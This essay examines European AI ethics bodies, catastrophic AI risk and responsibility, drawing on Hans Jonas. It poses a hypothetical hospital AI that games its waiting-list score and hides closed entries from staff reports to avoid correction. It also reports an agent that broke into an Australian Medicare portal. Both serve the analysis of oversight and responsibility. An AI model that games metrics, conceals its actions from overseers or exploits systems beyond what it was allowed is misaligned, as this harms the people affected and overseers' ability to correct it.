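The full opinion contains a more everyday counterexample. The council divides the world into humans, technical artefacts, and plants and animals, and it holds that plants and animals do not act in the strict sense either, except possibly a few clever species such as apes and crows. Yet gardeners lose control of knotweed, and farmers lose control of locusts, which can ruin a harvest without forming an intention to do so.

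Denying that machines can act does not rule out loss of control, though the two senses of "control" may make it seem to. When the council makes control a condition of action, it means agents' control over their own conduct. "Loss of control" refers to people's control over a system. A machine may lack the first kind of control without people having the second, as when a car rolls downhill with nobody at the wheel.

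The council's philosophy of action even allows for a description of what such a system does. A footnote in the full opinion distinguishes explaining an action by its purpose from explaining it by its causes. According to the council, the choice between them depends on the context, and ethics and law mainly concern purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a system will stay within its limits is asking about causes, and the council does not deny that these exist.

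A change in the meaning of "strong AI" seems to explain much of why the council loses sight of the danger. In paragraph 21 of the summary, the term covers AI that equals or surpasses human ability. Four paragraphs later, the council uses its own definition, which requires a mind and leaves out ability. A mindless machine that surpassed everyone at everything would therefore count as strong AI under the first definition but only as broad AI under the second.

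The full opinion describes language systems such as GPT-3 as becoming broader, and imagines future systems that combine language with other cognitive or motor skills, perhaps inside an advanced robot. The council treats this broadening as a matter of degree, gives no point at which it must stop, and attaches no special concern to its far end. It reserves the idea of a "qualitative leap" for the arrival of a mind. That is the right place for the leap when the question is who deserves moral consideration, but the gradual broadening matters more to the question of who can still switch the system off.

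The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" would have kept attention on what machines are able to do. The Deutscher Ethikrat mentions both, links them to transhumanism (the hope of overcoming human limits through technology) and to debates about a "singularity", and says they will play no role in what follows. In a footnote, it describes the singularity as a possible tipping point after which AI would surpass humans in every respect and could keep developing itself uncontrolled. The council therefore did name the risk of losing control, but only in a footnote, and it gave no argument for leaving it there.

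Buyx's record suggests that whether machines can act is a separate question from whether people can lose control of them. In March 2023 she denied that future machines could act intentionally, and in September 2026 she warned about AI agents that had left their secure environments. These statements conflict only if escaping requires intention.

### A hospital waiting list

To see what the safety argument needs, suppose a hospital wants patients to get their operations sooner. It trains software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out, receives a score after each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The hospital gives higher scores for fewer names on the waiting list. The software is allowed to move appointments, write to patients and close entries on the list.

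The managers wanted patients to get treatment, but they specified a short waiting list as the goal. Arranging operations shortens the list more slowly than asking patients to confirm within three days that they still need surgery and removing everyone who doesn't reply. The training therefore produces software that sends a great many letters asking for confirmation.

At this stage, the staff can still suspend the software and restore the names, but whenever they do, the list grows and the score falls. Now suppose the software also compiles the weekly report that the staff use to learn what it has been doing. Versions that leave the closed entries out of the report will be interrupted less often and score better, so the training will favour them. The software will then work against its own correction, even though nobody told it to hide anything, it does not fear suspension, and it may have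 no inner life.

Harm confined to one hospital's list would be a scandal, not a catastrophe. People concerned with AI safety worry about the same pattern in systems with much broader skills and wider access, where staff might discover the problem too late to fix it. Their argument requires a system that competently steers towards a result other than the one people wanted and finds ways around obstacles. These conditions would also explain resistance to being switched off, because a system that is off can make no further progress towards almost any target.

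All of this is goal-directed behaviour, but in a weaker sense than the German Ethics Council means when it denies that machines operate purposively. For the council, having a purpose means setting one's own goals and acting on reasons. The safety argument requires only that we can predict what a system will do from the result it steers towards. A chess program has no wish to win, but its opponent can still expect it to defend its king. The council itself describes reinforcement learning in these terms in paragraph 14, where the algorithm "optimises its activity for particular goals" and learns from feedback whether it has come closer to them.

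Steering towards a result is not enough to make a system dangerous. A thermostat does that, but it has only one way of affecting the room and no way of affecting the person who sets it. The danger of a goal-directed system comes from the range of means open to it. Experiments have to settle whether training produces systems that resist correction and whether people would catch them in time, since the Chinese room argument does not help with either question.

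German-language work on AI risk had treated superintelligence and artificial consciousness separately well before the council began. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper for an effective altruism foundation, covers them in separate chapters. Thomas Metzinger co-wrote the paper, and STOA published his proposal for an AI charter three years later.

### Could the limits of machines make them safe?

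A defender of exclusion could still argue that AI will never be capable enough to escape control. In paragraph 55, the council argues that nobody can fully simulate thinking, because human reason depends on a body and on personal involvement in the world, and that this limits how far AI can develop. If the limit were low enough, the defender would be right, and harm like that from the hospital's software would remain about the worst that could happen.

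This is the opinion's best support for exclusion, but it depends entirely on where the limit lies, which the council does not say. The council concedes that machines already beat people at chess and Go. In defining strong AI, it also allows that a machine might simulate human cognition perfectly without having a mind, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 55. In the full opinion, the council holds that generally intelligent behaviour is still a long way off, even at the level of function, and would also require a humanoid robot. But a system doesn't need to be a humanoid robot to send letters, move money or write code. The timescale was an estimate about engineering in March 2023, and a body that relied on it would have to keep checking it.

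The council also lists eight abilities that make up practical reason, including empathy, an understanding of moral vocabulary, the weighing of conflicting values, an intuitive grasp of complex situations and impulse control. It reports that people disagree about whether machines could simulate them. Some of these abilities would help a system evade control, but others would make it safer. Software that could plan far ahead but had no empathy and no sense of what words like "harm" mean to people would be more alarming than software that had both, so a machine's lack of full human reason is not a good reason to feel reassured.

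### The case for refusing to call machines agents

The council's side has a better reply, which is that talk of machines deciding and wanting lets developers blame the machines. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin insists that humans, as the actual agents, must not "duck away" behind a supposed autonomy of digital machines. He thinks digital technology widens human responsibility because it extends what people can bring about.

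The worry is realistic. A company whose product has injured people would rather say that the system went rogue than admit that its managers chose a foolish target and skipped the tests. Automation bias is a milder form of the same problem, in which users unconsciously hand responsibility to what the council calls "quasi-actors". In the hospital case, calling the software cunning easily draws attention away from whoever decided to count names instead of operations.

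The AI safety camp can accept all of this, and should probably be more careful with its language. But the reply settles only who is responsible for an uncontrollable system, and leaves open whether one could exist. If loss of control is possible, the reply makes the developers' position considerably worse. At the press conference, Nida-Rümelin said that people can neither delegate their responsibility to machines nor share it with them. If so, those who build a system that nobody can stop bear all the responsibility for it, and the council's remarks on negligence, which are about unintended but foreseeable results, would seem to apply to them.

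Refusing ever to describe machines as agents would also have a drawback, because engineers often have no better way to predict a complicated system than to ask what result it steers towards. An engineer who warns that the hospital's software will "try" to keep closed entries out of the report is predicting what it will do when the staff next look. The warning can be correct even if the software has no intentions, and a manager who hears it and leaves the score unchanged cannot blame the machine.

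## Did European bodies avoid the dispute over catastrophic risk, or settle it by leaving the risk out?

In 2018 and 2019, years before the extinction statement, members of the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI argued about how much the group's ethics guidelines should say about catastrophic risk. The group published a draft that still contained the disputed passage, and some members later told journalists how the argument had ended.

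### The disputed section

The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* on 18 December 2018. In the first chapter, the group starts from fundamental rights, with dignity first, and derives principles for AI from them. It then lists five "critical concerns", areas in which AI may violate these principles. Four are identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, scoring citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth is headed "Potential longer-term concerns".

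Under that heading, the experts concede that such concerns are speculative and that their probability may be very low from today's perspective, but they say the harm could in some instances be very high. Their three examples are artificial consciousness, meaning systems with subjective experience; artificial moral agents, which would reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them; and unsupervised, self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI not confined to one domain. They conclude that people should keep these possibilities in view and invest in reducing the uncertainty about them.

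Most of the substance is in the footnotes. In the footnote on AGI, the experts imagine a system that develops a more powerful successor, which may then develop another. Such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built them in, because nobody could be sure that its goals would survive the process. This loss-of-control scenario appears in a text written for the European Commission more than four years before the open letter of 2023.

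The footnote on moral agents is more relevant to the claim that the risk was left out. In it, the experts warn that such agents could make it hard to keep humans responsible and could threaten "the values of autonomy and self-determination". In their principle of autonomy, they also demand freedom from "subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems", which plainly covers an uncontrollable system. The section on longer-term concerns evidently fits the risk into an ethics of dignity and autonomy without difficulty.

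In a note above the list of critical concerns, the group admits that its members had not agreed on how far these areas raise concerns. Of the five concerns, only the fifth has its own note, in which the group calls it "highly controversial" among members and asks the public for comments.

### What the public told the group

The consultation closed on 1 February 2019, and the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) records more than 500 comments. Two of the responses took somewhat unexpected positions.

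CEC (2019), which represents managers across Europe, rejected the section. It opposed any view that would accept the possibility of artificial consciousness or grant rights to technical objects, calling such a view "contrary to a human-centred approach to AI". Of all the positions taken in the dispute, this comes closest to the exclusion claim's central premise, because CEC dismissed the long-term concerns on the basis of an ethics centred on human beings. But its objection was to machine consciousness and rights. It did not address self-improving AGI, which could become uncontrollable without having either. The drafters had made these concerns easy to confuse by listing conscious machines and uncontrollable ones together.

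The other response, Avin and Belfield's *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned neither the section nor AGI, although it came from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which might have been expected to defend the section. It praised the draft's requirements of robustness and safety, and proposed measures against criminals, terrorists and rogue states who might misuse AI. It recommended that developers hire people to attack their systems before anyone else does, protect whistleblowers, and assess the risks of some research before publishing it. It also suggested that under certain circumstances it might make sense to monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI, much as inspectors monitor fissile material.

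Tracking computer chips makes sense only if the possible harm is very large. Nobody would do it to stop a bank's software from rejecting the wrong loan applicants. So Avin and Belfield were asking for rules shaped by large-scale danger without naming the most extreme danger, and they remarked that the "robot apocalypse" story has obvious shortcomings. They may have thought this approach more persuasive, or simply more useful. Either way, the outside experts best placed to support the disputed section did not do so. The safety camp did have a possible ally inside the group, since the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists its co-founder Jaan Tallinn as one of the 52 members.

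### What was left in April

The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The best-known account of how the group arrived at them is *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, published it in English. Klöver and Fanta report that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely", apart from a hint in a footnote.

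That is slightly overstated, because the final guidelines still contain a short paragraph on potential longer-term concerns. In it, the experts say that such concerns can be hypothesised and call for regular assessments. The scenarios themselves are in a footnote, which says that some people consider AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence or transformative AI to be examples, while "many others believe these to be unrealistic". Klöver and Fanta give a slightly different wording, probably because the sentence was translated from English into German and back. In translation, "artificial general intelligence" became "strong AI", the same ambiguous term that caused difficulties in the German Ethics Council's opinion.

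The cuts were still deep. The finished guidelines omit the explanation of how a self-improving system might drift away from human values and the warning that moral agents could threaten human autonomy. The call to invest resources in understanding such risks became a call for assessments, with no mention of who should carry them out. The guidelines do name the risk and keep one recommendation that nobody would have made without considering it, but that recommendation is very weak.

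### Industry pressure or a quarrel among ethicists

Industry was well placed to influence the text. Klöver and Fanta count 23 company representatives among the 52 experts, from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobbying associations brings the number to 26, half the group. They also count four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who later became the group's best-known critic, also complained in slides on the European Parliament's website that the group had "only 4 philosophers".

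The evidence of industry pressure mostly concerns "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer at the online retailer Zalando, to define them. They held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger said industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC held Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, mainly responsible. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

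These red lines concern present or near-term technology, and most of them are what the AI ethics camp worries about. If industry got rid of them, it was protecting products and contracts, whatever it thought about superintelligence. The list of red lines also lost its name before the long-term section was cut. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, by the law firm Freshfields, reports that an earlier, leaked draft had a list of "Red Lines for the application of AI", which the published draft of December 2018 replaced with "critical concerns". The published draft still had the long-term section, which the members cut in the revision after the consultation.

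For the long-term section, Klöver and Fanta give a different cause. They report that two of the group's academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. This account is best read as one side's version, because the article quotes neither of them and the only member it quotes on the section is Metzinger, who lost the argument.

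The texts offer some support for this explanation. The note in the draft confirms that members disagreed sharply about this section, and the final footnote records the views of "some" and "many others" without resolving the disagreement. Neither passage identifies the doubters, though, and many of them may have come from companies. Klöver and Fanta mention that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board, which a suspicious reader could take as a sign that the two explanations are really one. But they report no such connection for Dignum, and a philosopher can find artificial consciousness far-fetched without a company's encouragement. Floridi was still arguing in 2025 that creating meaning is distinctively human.

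Companies may have had little to fear from the section. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a later position paper for AlgorithmWatch, that talk of long-term risk suits the industry because it threatens neither current business models nor investors' returns. If so, companies could accept a paragraph about the very distant future more easily than a ban on facial recognition. On the other hand, the Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, had warned in its response to the draft that the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress", and companies trying to sell AI to nervous customers might well have agreed.

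Industry pressure explains the loss of the red lines fairly well. Disagreement among the experts, including the ethicists, better explains the loss of the long-term section, though the testimony for this is thin. Industry held half the seats, so those who wanted to keep the section probably had few allies.

Metzinger drew no such distinction. He accused industry of "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides for the European Parliament as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace binding rules. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. He also called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, since only people can be trustworthy. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the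 world on the subject.

Metzinger had an ally in Olle Häggström, the Swedish mathematician whose account of the two camps appeared five years later. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) wrote that he and Metzinger had worked together on passages that the group did not adopt. He shared Metzinger's disappointment, and quoted with approval his view that the "legal anchoring in European fundamental values is excellent" but that the substance on long-term risks had been destroyed. Neither man saw any tension between these judgements. They wanted guidelines founded on fundamental rights to deal with catastrophic risk, and when the guidelines didn't, they blamed the process rather than the foundation.

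Metzinger did not always raise long-term risk, however. A year later, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, attacked the Commission's White Paper on AI in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the Commission had purged the ethics, left out autonomous weapons and used the group's few ethicists as a fig leaf, but they did not mention AGI.

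### The dispute outside the committees

The quarrel between the camps does appear in European public life, although it often looks different from the American version. If the exclusion claim were right about Europe in general, we might expect the quarrel to be missing there too.

Sweden had a prominent academic on each side of the argument over the guidelines. Häggström works at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and Dignum has been a professor at Umeå University since 2018. If the report of her threat is accurate, the dispute in the expert group was Europeans' own rather than one brought over from California.

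In Germany the subject came up at a press briefing on 1 December 2023, two weeks after OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. The transcript, Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023) ("Is AI on the way to superintelligence?"), opens with the moderator defending the choice of topic. He recalled people objecting earlier that year that vague worries about the future concealed real problems such as bias and the market power of a few firms. He thought the debate had matured enough to discuss AGI without drawing that objection.

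Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist at Tübingen, came closest to the ethics camp's usual position. She saw "alignment", the effort to make AI systems follow human values, as something of a marketing gag. In her view, OpenAI imagines a malicious superintelligence and then supplies the tools against it, while ignoring years of work on fairness and accountability. She also asked whose values the systems should follow, since right-wing populists have human values too.

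Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at Aachen, took the most drastic position on the panel. He said that research aimed at creating AGI ought to be banned because society was nowhere near ready to handle it responsibly. He then agreed with Heesen that the question was whose values. He added that part of the danger already exists, when people credit chatbots with abilities they lack, a concern more typical of the ethics camp.

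Kristian Kersting, a machine learning researcher in Darmstadt and the panel's sceptic, did not expect AGI in the foreseeable future. He also suspected that German law forbids anyone to build it, because Germany prohibits cloning and he saw no difference between copying a human being biologically and doing so in silicon. The legal argument is doubtful, since a machine with general abilities need not be a copy of anybody. The analogy is still relevant to dignity, because the EU Charter places its own ban on reproductive cloning under the heading "Dignity". Kersting did not mention dignity, but arguing from one of its best-known applications led him to oppose building AGI, which is central to the safety camp's fears. Hoos also opposed building AGI and agreed that it was still a long way off.

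The Paris AI summit of February 2025 was more openly hostile, but it is weaker evidence about Europe. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed the summit as a chance to marginalise existential risk for good. He reports that Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, complained that the effort to address the risk had been "guillotined", and that the computer scientist Stuart Russell protested too. MacCarthy, Tegmark and Russell all work in the United States. The people who pushed the risk aside in Paris were also mainly politicians keen on innovation, and MacCarthy worried that bias might be downgraded along with extinction, so the conflict was between economic ambition and caution about either problem.

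The AlgorithmWatch position paper of September 2025 is a clearer European example. In it, Loi and colleagues object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They argue that its calculations leave no room for human rights or for values such as dignity and autonomy, so present harms count as negligible next to extinction. As long as this method prevails, they write, near-term and long-term perspectives remain "structurally at odds". AlgorithmWatch therefore uses dignity to argue against the safety camp, and it sees a conflict between the two perspectives that goes beyond competition for attention.

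However, Loi and colleagues object to a way of ranking risks, and they do not leave catastrophic risk out. They say they take long-term risks seriously, and they accept that future people matter. They also outline their own route to disaster, in which human rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against existential threats.

By 2026 the German-speaking debate had two recognisable sides, with Winter and Bareis and colleagues on one and Buyx and the professors who demanded red lines on the other. They disagree publicly, mostly without the personal bitterness of the English-speaking dispute. Several of them come from the same fields as the official bodies, applied ethics and technology assessment, so European indifference to catastrophic risk can't explain the lack of dispute inside those bodies.

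### What remains of the exclusion claim

The High-Level Expert Group's December draft describes catastrophic risk in some detail, and its final guidelines still name it. The EGE's statement does leave the risk out, at least where loss of control is concerned. The claim that catastrophic risk is absent from what European bodies wrote is therefore a false generalisation from some bodies to all.

The causal part of the claim, that these bodies had no quarrel because they never considered the risk, is weaker. The expert group's members considered the risk, quarrelled about it, and then removed most of the text about it. Since the omission resulted from a conflict, it cannot explain a lack of conflict. It may still be true that leaving a subject out helps a committee stay together. If two well-known ethicists really were about to resign, the cut may have saved the group from a public split. The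 footnote that replaced the section does little more than record that people disagree, which is close to the refusal to engage that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe.

A committee can settle a dispute over any subject by leaving that subject out, and dignity played no part in this case. The recorded objection was that the catastrophic scenarios are unrealistic, which is a judgement about what machines will be able to do. No one in the group is reported to have argued that human dignity leaves no room for catastrophic risk.

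A defender of the exclusion claim can reply that a temporary group in which industry held half the seats does not show how a standing ethics council would act. The EGE itself seems to have seen the difference. In a letter that the Commission published on 5 February 2019, the EGE's chair, Christiane Woopen, told the Commission's president that her group had "serious concerns" about the early work on AI ethics. Research Professional News' *Ethicist raises serious concerns about Commission approach to AI* (2019) quotes her warning against treating "technological mastery" as an end in itself. The Center for Data Innovation had also singled out that phrase in the draft, but it thought Europe needed to pursue mastery more vigorously. A council of scholars with no products to sell would presumably have been more willing to keep the red lines.

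It is less clear that such a council would have kept the long-term section, since the reported threat to resign came from academics of the kind who sit on ethics councils. The German Ethics Council had no company delegations, yet in 2023 it too used footnotes to record its members' disagreement about machine understanding and to mention uncontrolled self-improvement. The expert group's draft shows that some people cared a good deal about the subject, but the final text also has little more than a footnote, and anyone who read only that text might reasonably conclude that nobody had cared much.

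## Can the European idea of responsibility cover a catastrophe?

The German Ethics Council holds that machines bear no responsibility, so people must answer for whatever machines do. The first half of the integration claim starts from this view. If people answer for a diagnostic program that misses a tumour, they should also answer for a system that ruins a whole society, and an ethics council needs no new principle to demand this. Whether that follows depends on what responsibility consists of, which the council describes fairly precisely.

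### A relation with five places

In paragraph 41 of its summary, the council describes responsibility as a relation with five parts: somebody is responsible for something, towards the people affected, before an authority, under a norm. A pharmacist who hands out the wrong tablets is responsible for the mistake towards the patient, before a court or a professional chamber, under the rules for dispensing medicines. The patient was wronged, and the court can demand an explanation and impose a penalty.

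Checking each place in turn shows how little some claims of responsibility specify. A company that calls itself responsible for safe AI has said who is responsible and for what, but it may not have said who could hold it to account or by what standard. In its press release, the German Ethics Council (2023) quotes Julian Nida-Rümelin as saying that AI "cannot substitute human intelligence, responsibility, or judgment". This rules out AI for the first place, the one who is responsible, but does not fill the other four.

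The pharmacist did not mean to harm anyone. The council allows for such cases in paragraph 39, where it points out that an action can have results the actor did not intend but could have recognised. These results raise the question of negligence, which the council considers an important issue for AI.

In paragraph 42 the council adds that people who assess new technology often face high uncertainty, some of which nobody can remove, and that anyone who assigns responsibility must take this into account. The remark could equally support leniency towards developers, because they could not have known what would happen, or severity, because they knew about the uncertainty and went ahead anyway. The council does not choose between these readings, though the choice matters a great deal for catastrophic risk.

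An AI system involves more people than a sale at a pharmacy counter. In paragraph 44 the council concedes that it is often hard to determine how much responsibility each party bears when individuals, institutions and the state all have a part and the systems may be opaque. It calls for an appropriate arrangement of "multi-actor responsibility" but does not describe one.

### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

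A 2026 Australian case is a good test of this account. It involves an AI agent, a language model that has tools such as a web browser and chooses its own steps towards a goal.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an unreleased model. ABC Color's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026) reports that the model's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

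There the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It was 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia, which is presumably why reports give both dates.

The damage was small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". OpenAI told the Australian authorities in September that it had found no evidence that the agent saw credentials, but ABC Color lists them among the things the model consulted.

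#### Who was responsible, and for what

OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the first place. The agent worked out its own route to the data, but "People set the goals and provision the means", as the security executive Loris Degioanni said in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. People at OpenAI chose the task, ran the model without the usual safeguards, and gave it access to the internet. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought the last decision was the easiest to avoid. He said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that the solution can be as simple as disconnecting the computer.

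The Australian government also bore some responsibility. Its portal was an outdated system, and it did not notice the intrusion until OpenAI reported it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to cover this failure as well. But a homeowner with a weak lock does not take on part of the burglar's guilt. Likewise, OpenAI was responsible for the break-in, and the agency that ran the portal was responsible for its security. This suggests a way to meet the council's demand in paragraph 44, which is to ask what each party had to answer for rather than divide a single responsibility into shares.

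One of the two things OpenAI had to answer for was the intrusion, which it did not intend. Whether it was negligent depends on whether its staff could have foreseen something like it. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, found it "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned, since developers program these models to overcome obstacles. If she is right, it was foreseeable that an agent trained this way would treat a refusal as another obstacle.

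OpenAI was also slow to report the incident. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but did not write to the Australian agency until 10 September. The team used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The delay in reporting was an ordinary human failure, and we can judge it without a theory of machine agency.

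#### Before whom, and under which norm

Those affected were the agency, whose system the agent had entered, and the Australian public, whose trust in Medicare was at stake. The authority was parliament. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to attend. Kwon promised immediate notification in future, more monitoring during training, and a review of tests going back to November 2025.

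It was much harder to find a legal norm that applied. Australian law forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but the lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that such offences are hard to apply to AI agents. An agent has no legal personality, so in law it can have neither intent nor knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the intent and knowledge of the person or company that deployed it, which is very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. The federal police explain in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that they had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

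Hattie's difficulty is the one a prosecutor would face in applying the council's doctrine. The machine has no intentions, and the people involved did not intend the result. "Responsibility stays with people" is therefore only a partial answer, because the law must also include an offence that people can commit without intending the result.

There was not even a duty to report breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome one, and acknowledged that for now they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

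In November the Australian government began to fill the gap by accepting 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including mandatory reporting. The review also suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by models they develop. Such an offence would make negligence, in the sense of the council's paragraph 39, a crime. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in parliament in 2027.

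The five-place relation fits the case well and shows where Australian law had a gap. But everyone involved survived the mistake, so OpenAI could apologise, the agency could secure its server, and parliament could plan a law for the next time.

### The same places in a catastrophe

Suppose some years later a far more capable agent receives an equally harmless task. It works around an obstacle and spreads through the networks that run power and water in many countries. Nobody can remove it, and in the worst case everyone dies.

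It is still possible to say who was responsible, though there may be more candidates. Several companies may have raced to build such systems, each pointing out that a rival would have gone ahead anyway. The council recognises collective action in paragraph 39, but only where people have coordinated from the outset, which competitors in a race have not. As in the Medicare case, a company answers for its own decision to build and run a system, whatever its rivals would have done.

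Negligence may even be easier to establish than in Australia. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so his company could hardly claim that the danger was unimaginable. It might reply that it foresaw disaster only in general and not this sequence of events. That defence is weak, because a driver who speeds through a village is negligent even if he doesn't know which child will step into the road.

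The first difficulty is that a catastrophe would affect everyone alive, and perhaps everyone who would otherwise have been born. The dead cannot complain, but others can complain for them if anyone survives. People who never come into existence are a stranger case, because it is not obvious that anyone has wronged them.

Responsibility requires an authority to answer to, and this condition could not be met at all after a catastrophe. After extinction, there would be no parliament to summon witnesses and no police to take reports. If people survived but had permanently lost control, courts might still sit, but they could not enforce anything. The preamble to the German constitution does name God as an authority that would outlast humanity, since the German people declare themselves conscious of their responsibility "before God and man". But an ethics council that advises people of every faith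 and none cannot base its argument on responsibility to God.

Norms that worked only through penalties and compensation would cover a catastrophe poorly. A company can pay no more than it owns. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, one a thousand times larger costs it nothing extra, so the threat of damages gives it no further reason to be careful. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

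All these failures occur because the questions are asked after the event, but they can also be asked beforehand. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers before anyone gets into difficulty, and the pool manager can check at noon whether the lifeguard is in the chair. On this reading, the authority need not survive the catastrophe, because its job is to inspect those who could cause one. A regulator with the power to do so would fill the fourth place today.

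Australia's plans would give AI developers duties that apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that developers would have to identify and manage serious risks, maintain security controls at every stage of development, and allow independent evaluation of their models.

Treating responsibility as forward-looking also settles the ambiguity in the council's remark about uncertainty. A judge reviewing past harm can excuse a developer who could not have foreseen it. But an inspector acting beforehand has no reason to accept ignorance as an excuse, because a developer who does not know whether a system will stay under control can still wait and find out.

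The forward-looking version of responsibility does not explain why anyone should have a duty to protect humanity's survival. A lifeguard owes something to the swimmers in the pool, but people who might live in 300 years do not exist yet, and they never will if humanity ends before then.

### Hans Jonas and the duty that humanity continue

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas addressed this problem in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that earlier ethics was made for actions with near and limited effects, such as keeping a promise or helping a neighbour. Modern technology had given people power over the distant future and the conditions of life on earth, and he thought their duties had to grow with that power.

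Jonas distinguishes two meanings of "responsibility". The first is accountability for what a person has done, which is the concern of courts. The second is responsibility for what is yet to be done, which arises when something vulnerable depends on a person's power. His model for the second is a parent with a newborn child. The child has made no agreement and can give nothing in return, but for Jonas the parent has a duty simply because the child needs care and the parent can provide it. His other example is the statesman, whose responsibility extends to citizens not yet born.

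From this Jonas derives a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". The duty is to the idea of humanity. He does not base it on a right of future people to exist, because he accepts that what does not exist has no rights. Human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility, so if they disappeared, responsibility would disappear too. Jonas concludes that the first responsibility of responsible beings is to ensure that such beings continue to exist.

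Jonas's imperative fills the third place in the relation without needing a victim who could complain. It also stays close to the concerns of the German council, which ties responsibility to human authorship. A species that had lost all authorship would have lost what Jonas wanted to preserve. Because of the word "genuine", the imperative rules out both extinction and a future in which people survive but no longer direct their own affairs. That would include the creeping loss of autonomy that Armin Grunwald feared.

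Jonas's fear of technology did not depend on machines having minds. In a 1950s essay on cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, he argued that a machine can serve a purpose without having one of its own, as a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship serves the navy's purpose. He would have agreed with the council that machines do not act, yet he thought technology might destroy humanity. He worried that development gathers momentum, because people are free to take the first step but each step makes the next one harder to refuse. The council's concept of path dependence describes the same process on a smaller scale.

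### When the bad forecast comes first

Unlike the council, Jonas also gives a rule for decisions under uncertainty. When forecasts conflict and the stakes are high enough, the bad forecast takes precedence over the good one. If one expert predicts that a new kind of AI will cure most diseases, another predicts that nobody will be able to stop it, and neither can refute the other, those in charge should proceed as if the second might well be right.

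He had several reasons for this. Technology takes large steps and may leave no time to correct mistakes, unlike evolution, which proceeds in small steps and can tolerate them. The distant effects of technology are also too uncertain to calculate with confidence. His main reason was moral. Every action puts other people's interests at some risk, so a rule against all such risks would forbid people to do anything. But nobody may gamble with the whole existence of humanity, because it is not theirs to risk.

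One objection is that such a rule could forbid almost any innovation, since somebody can tell a frightening story about every new vaccine or power source. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because doing nothing is also risky. A country that refused to develop AI might lack the medicine that would have stopped the next pandemic.

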